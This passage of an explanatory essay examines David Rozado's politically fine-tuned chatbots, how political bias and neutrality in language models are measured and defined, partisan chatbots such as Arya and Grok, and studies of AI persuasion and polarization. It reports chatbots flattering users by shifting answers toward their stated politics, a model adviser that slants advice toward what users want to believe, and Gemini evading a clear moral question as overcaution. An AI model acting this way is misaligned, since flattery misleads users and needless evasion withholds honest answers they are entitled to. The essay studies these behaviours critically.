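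RightWingGPT's vocabulary was only slightly Republican, while LeftWingGPT's was strongly Democratic. Rozado suggests that LeftWingGPT may simply be more partisan, or that Republican phrases such as "marine corps" may be rarer in ordinary English. A simpler possibility is that both models started on the Democratic side. They probably did, because every ordinary conversational model in the study, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote more like the Democrats. If both started at −3 on an invented scale where negative scores are Democratic, and training moved each 4 points in opposite directions, LeftWingGPT would finish at −7 and RightWingGPT at +1. RightWingGPT's small score would then reflect a large shift. Comparing scores from before and after training would test this.

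Base models still scored near the centre on the quizzes, but the report's other three measures showed a mild left lean. Rozado took this as a sign that some of the bias comes from the original training text and that later training may amplify it. He also noted that base models' incoherent writing could make their lean look weaker than it is, in which case later training might have added little.

### What nobody measured about DepolarizingGPT

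Rozado left DepolarizingGPT out of the 2025 report, so the published evidence for its moderation consists of quiz scores from a method whose central weakness he had already conceded. He wrote that its centre score reflected moderate views rather than strong ones that cancelled out, but his reason was that he had designed it to be moderate, and he did not publish a breakdown of its individual answers. The score could still be the result of strong views cancelling out. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) disputes the common finding that the political biases of language models are small.

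Rozado built LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT from several publications and many writers, but he built DepolarizingGPT from the philosophy of one think tank, the Institute for Cultural Evolution. On the institute's *Online Exercises* page, the chatbot appears beside a two-minute test of the visitor's "political developmentalism", the outlook that the institute promotes. The chatbot's third answer therefore gives one school's view of how the left-wing and right-wing answers fit together, rather than a neutral one. A libertarian, a socialist and a Catholic conservative would each integrate left and right differently.

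Rozado's scores for DepolarizingGPT may not apply to the current version, because he tested it when gpt-3.5-turbo wrote the integrating answer, and GPT-4o now does. In his 2025 ranking of 20 conversational models from least to most biased, all 20 leaned left, with GPT-3.5 Turbo 10th and GPT-4o 17th. McIntosh doesn't say whether anyone retrained GPT-4o for the chatbot or only gave it instructions, and neither man appears to have published a test of the new version.

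Rozado and McIntosh designed the chatbot to change people, but they have measured only the models, and no published study appears to have tested the chatbot's effect on its users. Even a perfectly moderate answer might leave readers as hostile to the other party as before. In a related study, University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from an ordinary ChatGPT, a liberal version or a conservative one. Members of both parties moved towards the slant of the biased version they talked to. If partisan answers are that persuasive, showing two opposed ones together might cancel their influence, or each reader might absorb the one they prefer.

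Finding out would require a trial that randomly assigned people to receive all three answers, only the integrating answer, or answers from an ordinary chatbot, and measured their feelings about the other party before and some weeks after. Surveying the site's visitors would not be enough, because people who seek out a depolarizing chatbot are probably already less hostile than average.

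## What Rozado argued about cheap steering and pluralism, and how it stands now

Rozado built the first RightWingGPT as a warning, and he explained his fears in a March 2023 brief. He expected conversational AI to replace search engines and people to depend on it for everyday decisions. His experiment had shown that giving such a system a political slant takes little data and money. Rozado argued that a slanted chatbot attracts people who want their views confirmed and drives away people who disagree, many of whom will look for a chatbot closer to their own politics. Each side would then learn about the world from a chatbot that confirmed its views, and the two sides would move further apart. He described this to The New York Times as "information bubbles on steroids", according to an extract on Slashdot.

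RightWingGPT supports only one step of this argument, that steering a model is cheap. The other steps are forecasts about how people will behave, which Rozado could not test with a model he never released. The argument doesn't depend on anyone setting out to build a partisan chatbot, because the sorting has already begun if ChatGPT leans left and conservatives leave it for that reason.

### Two opposite risks

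Nearly two years later, most conversational models still leaned the same way, and Rozado's January 2025 report considered what would happen if this continued. Rozado thought a shared lean could make opinion more uniform, leaving society with fewer ideas for solving complicated problems. It could also split the public into people who accept AI answers as authoritative and people who see them as a tool of manipulation. The danger from 2023 also remained, because better open models and cheaper fine-tuning could lead to chatbots with all sorts of political and religious views, and to echo chambers.

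Rozado recommends that each system be neutral, because he sees risks both in a shared political lean and in a variety of leans. He wants chatbots to be accurate about facts and to avoid taking sides on lawful normative questions that divide people along party lines. He thinks companies should disclose their training data and design choices and publish measurements of their models' bias. He also wants independent organisations to monitor the models continuously, so that developers aren't the only judges of their own products.

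In 2023, cheap fine-tuning was Rozado's reason for alarm. In his 2025 report, he also uses it as evidence that the left lean "is not inevitable". He is right that training which moves a model to the right could also move one to the middle. But that is much harder than building RightWingGPT, which only had to be recognisably right-wing. A neutral model has to strike a fair balance on every political question anyone asks it, and DepolarizingGPT's quiz scores are weak evidence that it does.

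### Many views in one chatbot, or many chatbots

Pluralism can mean one chatbot that gives every user several views of an issue, or a market of chatbots with one view each, where users see different views only if they use more than one chatbot. Rozado favours the first and warns against the second. In the 2023 brief, he hoped that chatbots offering "diverse sources and legitimate viewpoints" would help people notice their blind spots.

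This explains how Rozado could build partisan models while warning about partisan chatbots. The three-answer website shows each partisan reply next to its opposite. That layout is the safeguard, since nothing in either model makes it present the other side. If he had released RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT as separate apps, they would have been the echo chambers he described.

The three-answer format only partly fits his call for neutrality, because the integrating answer takes its own position. The format also treats every prompt as a political dispute. If a visitor asked whether vaccines cause autism, the left and right answers would either repeat each other or present a settled question as open. A design closer to his principles would state the agreed facts once, then give the competing arguments about values.

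There is some support for showing the same reader both sides. Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, cite experimental work in which people who saw large, balanced sets of verifiable facts on a controversial issue could become more moderate. But balanced facts differ from a pair of partisan essays, which may not have the same effect.

### Who decides what is neutral?

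Rozado's remedy requires someone to separate factual questions from normative ones. His 2023 list of normative questions includes immigration quotas. Whether a country should have them depends on values, but people also argue about their effects on wages and public spending, which economists can measure. Telling a chatbot to stick to the facts doesn't determine which findings it should mention or how it should frame them. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) points out that a writer can mislead with only true statements, by leaving some out or by framing the rest.

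The economist Paul Krugman has a more partisan objection. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, he argues that Republicans regard a decent summary of expert views as left-wing because they have taken positions on climate and economic policy that contradict informed opinion. On this account, Elon Musk could move Grok to the right only by making it accept conspiracy theories. RightWingGPT's misinformation about climate change fits this view well. But the objection covers only part of what Rozado found, since ChatGPT also opposed the death penalty, and expert evidence doesn't settle whether that position is right.

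Too much caution also causes problems. In February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and the response was that this was for each person to decide. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, uses the episode in *AI's Political Architecture* as a warning against neutrality at all costs.

Someone must also decide which viewpoints a neutral answer includes. Rozado wrote of "legitimate" opinions in 2023 and "lawful" ones in 2025. Lawfulness is easier to check, but it varies between countries, and in the United States it excludes almost no opinion. His condition that the question must split people along party lines narrows the scope, but it lets the parties determine which questions qualify. A party could force chatbots to stay silent on a settled question simply by contesting it.

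Rozado suggested that public bodies buy only AI systems that meet standards for transparency and bias. Later in 2025, President Trump imposed a similar rule, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. According to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, the order's list of ideological biases includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Many Americans would call an answer that left out systemic racism slanted, so the order's definition of neutrality is itself a political position.

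Stray also rejects an idea in Rozado's report, that a neutral AI "informs rather than persuades", because good evidence ought to change people's minds. If a developer trained a chatbot to have no effect on anyone's vote, it might learn to hide important information or lie to keep users' views from changing.

His alternative is to ask people on each side of a dispute whether an answer fairly includes their view. If $a_L(r)$ and $a_R(r)$ are the shares of the left and of the right who say that answer $r$ does, the best answer is

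$$r^* = \arg\max_r \, a_L(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_L(r) = a_R(r)$$

Suppose 80% of the left and 20% of the right approve of one answer, 15% of each side approve of a second, vague answer, and 55% of each side approve of a third. Nobody has to say where the political centre is to apply the rule, which rejects the first answer as unequal and prefers the third to the second.

The rule requires someone to define the sides, and Stray thinks a practical test could handle perhaps three to five groups. He expects low scores on the most bitterly disputed subjects, maybe 20% from each side, because partisans tend to see bias even in careful reporting. DepolarizingGPT's three answers might score fairly well if people judge them together, since each side would find an answer written for it, but the integrating answer alone might score much worse.

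How to measure neutrality is as disputed as how to define it. Anthropic and OpenAI have tested their own models for political bias, using their own models as judges. Hall objects that the public won't trust companies that grade themselves, and reports that language models' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. His second point also weakens the two measures in Rozado's 2025 report that used a language model as judge. Tests by outsiders are disputed too. After The Washington Post published its 2026 test of chatbots, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, argued that the newspaper's method was unsound.

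### The case for a market

Rozado presented his work in March 2025 at a meeting at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. According to the institution's account, several participants preferred and expected what he had warned against, a market of models with different political values. Companies would show customers a menu listing each model's measured slant. The participants acknowledged that such a market could create echo chambers but thought it was better than letting a few companies set political beliefs for everyone. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh said an American law requiring neutral AI would probably violate the First Amendment.

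This is a serious problem for Rozado's solution. If every large chatbot followed the same definition of neutrality, whoever wrote it would decide for everyone which opinions deserve a hearing, which is another form of the uniformity Rozado fears. A market of different chatbots avoids this, and Hall told Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that people feel less coerced when they can choose. He also asked whether it is good for someone's chosen AI to tell them only what they already believe.

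Stray also replies to the market's defenders that a chatbot with declared politics still has to answer thousands of questions its makers never considered. His example is Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory disputed between Armenia and Azerbaijan. Researchers found that language models assigned it to different countries depending on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Calling a model conservative or progressive doesn't settle how it should answer such questions, so even a partisan chatbot needs a fair default for most of the world's disputes.

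The history of newspapers suggests that cheap production alone won't determine which kind of market develops. Hall notes that in 1870 almost 90% of the American urban dailies that covered politics advertised a party connection. In the twentieth century printing became cheaper, and papers began to compete on neutral facts as well. Later, cable television and the internet made publishing cheaper again, and partisan news returned. Rozado's $300 cost shows that partisan chatbots are affordable, but their success also depends on what customers want.

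### Partisan chatbots in practice

Some companies have now tried to sell politically aligned chatbots. In 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave the Political Compass and the Pew quiz to five mainstream chatbots and two from conservative social networks, using the wording of Rozado's 2024 prompts. The researchers asked each question three times in new conversations and used the most common answer.

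Arya, from the network Gab, scored as the most conservative of the seven. It landed in the Pew quiz's furthest-right group and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied between tries, and it sometimes scrambled the words, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Truth Search, from Donald Trump's network Truth Social, runs on the AI search company Perplexity's system, and the only outlets it cited were a handful of conservative ones. It still scored left of centre on both quizzes, so choosing conservative sources was not enough to make its answers conservative.

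Grok shows how quickly an owner can intervene. In July 2025, its answer for the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response", and the next day a new version's answer was low birth rates. Brookings found that Grok had moved right on the Political Compass since Rozado's test but was still classed as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. Steering a model is fast and cheap, as Rozado said, but shifting its overall politics is harder than changing one answer.

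### What users want

Rozado assumed that people look for agreement. The largest test of this assumption is a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Hall. They gave 24 language models questions on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans who compared the answers. Most models seemed left-leaning, even to many Democrats. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less slanted. Republicans became more interested in using the models, though only "modestly", according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025).

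Hall reports that Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated neutral answers higher in quality than slanted ones, even though each party rated answers slanted its own way higher than the other party did. This is the best evidence against Rozado's forecast, because it suggests that a neutral chatbot could outcompete a partisan one.

It may overstate the appeal of neutrality, though. Rating a few answers in a survey is different from choosing a model to use for a year, and many people who praise balanced news watch something else. Readers may also find an answer unslanted because it matches what they already think. Brookings cites Stanford researchers who reached the opposite conclusion, that users tend to prefer models that share their beliefs.

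### Echo chambers without partisan chatbots

In Rozado's argument, people who want agreement have to find a chatbot that shares their political leaning. Soares and colleagues, at the University of Campinas in Brazil, found that ordinary chatbots may make that search unnecessary. They gave 21 models 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics and required answers on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Some runs included no information about the user, and others included a single sentence stating that the user identified with the left or with the right.

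The researchers scored the 47,376 answers on an index from −4 (left) to +4 (right). A model that agrees with a left-wing statement (+1) and disagrees with its right-wing opposite (−1) gets −2 for that pair. If it reverses both answers for a right-wing user, it gets +2. Without information about the user, 20 of the 21 models scored left of zero. When given that information, all 21 moved towards the user's side, and most crossed to the right of zero for a right-wing user. This shift in a model's score was often larger than the differences between models.

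Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, moved the least, but that hardly shows that its answers were consistent. It agreed with more than 90% of the statements whoever the user was, and because the statements came in opposing pairs, it must often have agreed with both sides.

These results make steering look even cheaper than Rozado claimed, because one sentence achieved what he had used thousands of training examples to do, at least for answers on a fixed scale. They also make the Hoover participants' menu less useful, since a "slightly left" label would mislead a conservative whose chatbot has learned their politics and now agrees with them. However, the researchers told the models the user's politics outright, and it is less clear how far models adapt to hints in normal conversation. Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, advises users to ask for arguments on both sides (La Banca, 2026, *Artificial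 intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*).

Egorov and Sonin (2026) complicate the usual picture of an echo chamber with a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*. The AI in their model knows more than its user and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it slants its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can discount the slant, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Other users treat the slanted advice as accurate, and their beliefs become more polarized.

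The distortion does the most harm when people's political preferences conflict with their existing beliefs. If a voter wants a tax cut but suspects that it would increase the deficit, a flattering adviser could talk her out of that suspicion, whereas a voter who never had it has less to lose. The result concerns an idealised adviser and doesn't draw on data from real users, but it suggests that Rozado, in worrying about people whose beliefs a chatbot merely confirms, may have overlooked those most at risk.

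### From persuasion to polarization

Rozado's argument also requires that chatbots can change political opinions, and they can. In an early 2024 experiment that Stray describes, Yujin Potter and colleagues had people talk about politics with several language models. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone, but people of all political orientations became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden.

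Persuasion doesn't always lead to polarization. Suppose Democrats average −4 on a left-right scale and Republicans +4, and a chatbot moves its users one point towards its own slant. If everyone uses a liberal chatbot, the averages become −5 and +3, and the gap is still 8. If each party uses a chatbot from its own side, the gap grows to 10. If each uses the other side's, it shrinks to 6. Potter's result resembles the first case, which is the uniformity Rozado added to his argument in 2025. His original fear of polarization comes true only if people choose chatbots from their own side, or if a single chatbot adapts to each user.

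The University of Washington experiment with liberal and conservative chatbots did not test this sorting. According to the Hoover Institution, its 300 participants did not know that a chatbot might be biased, so they could not have picked one for its politics. Those with more interest in language models, or more knowledge of how they work, seemed less likely to change their minds. This gives some support to Rozado's call for disclosure, although knowing how chatbots work differs from reading a label on one. The reported results of both experiments cover opinions and voting plans, but not dislike of the other party, which can grow even among people whose opinions have not changed.
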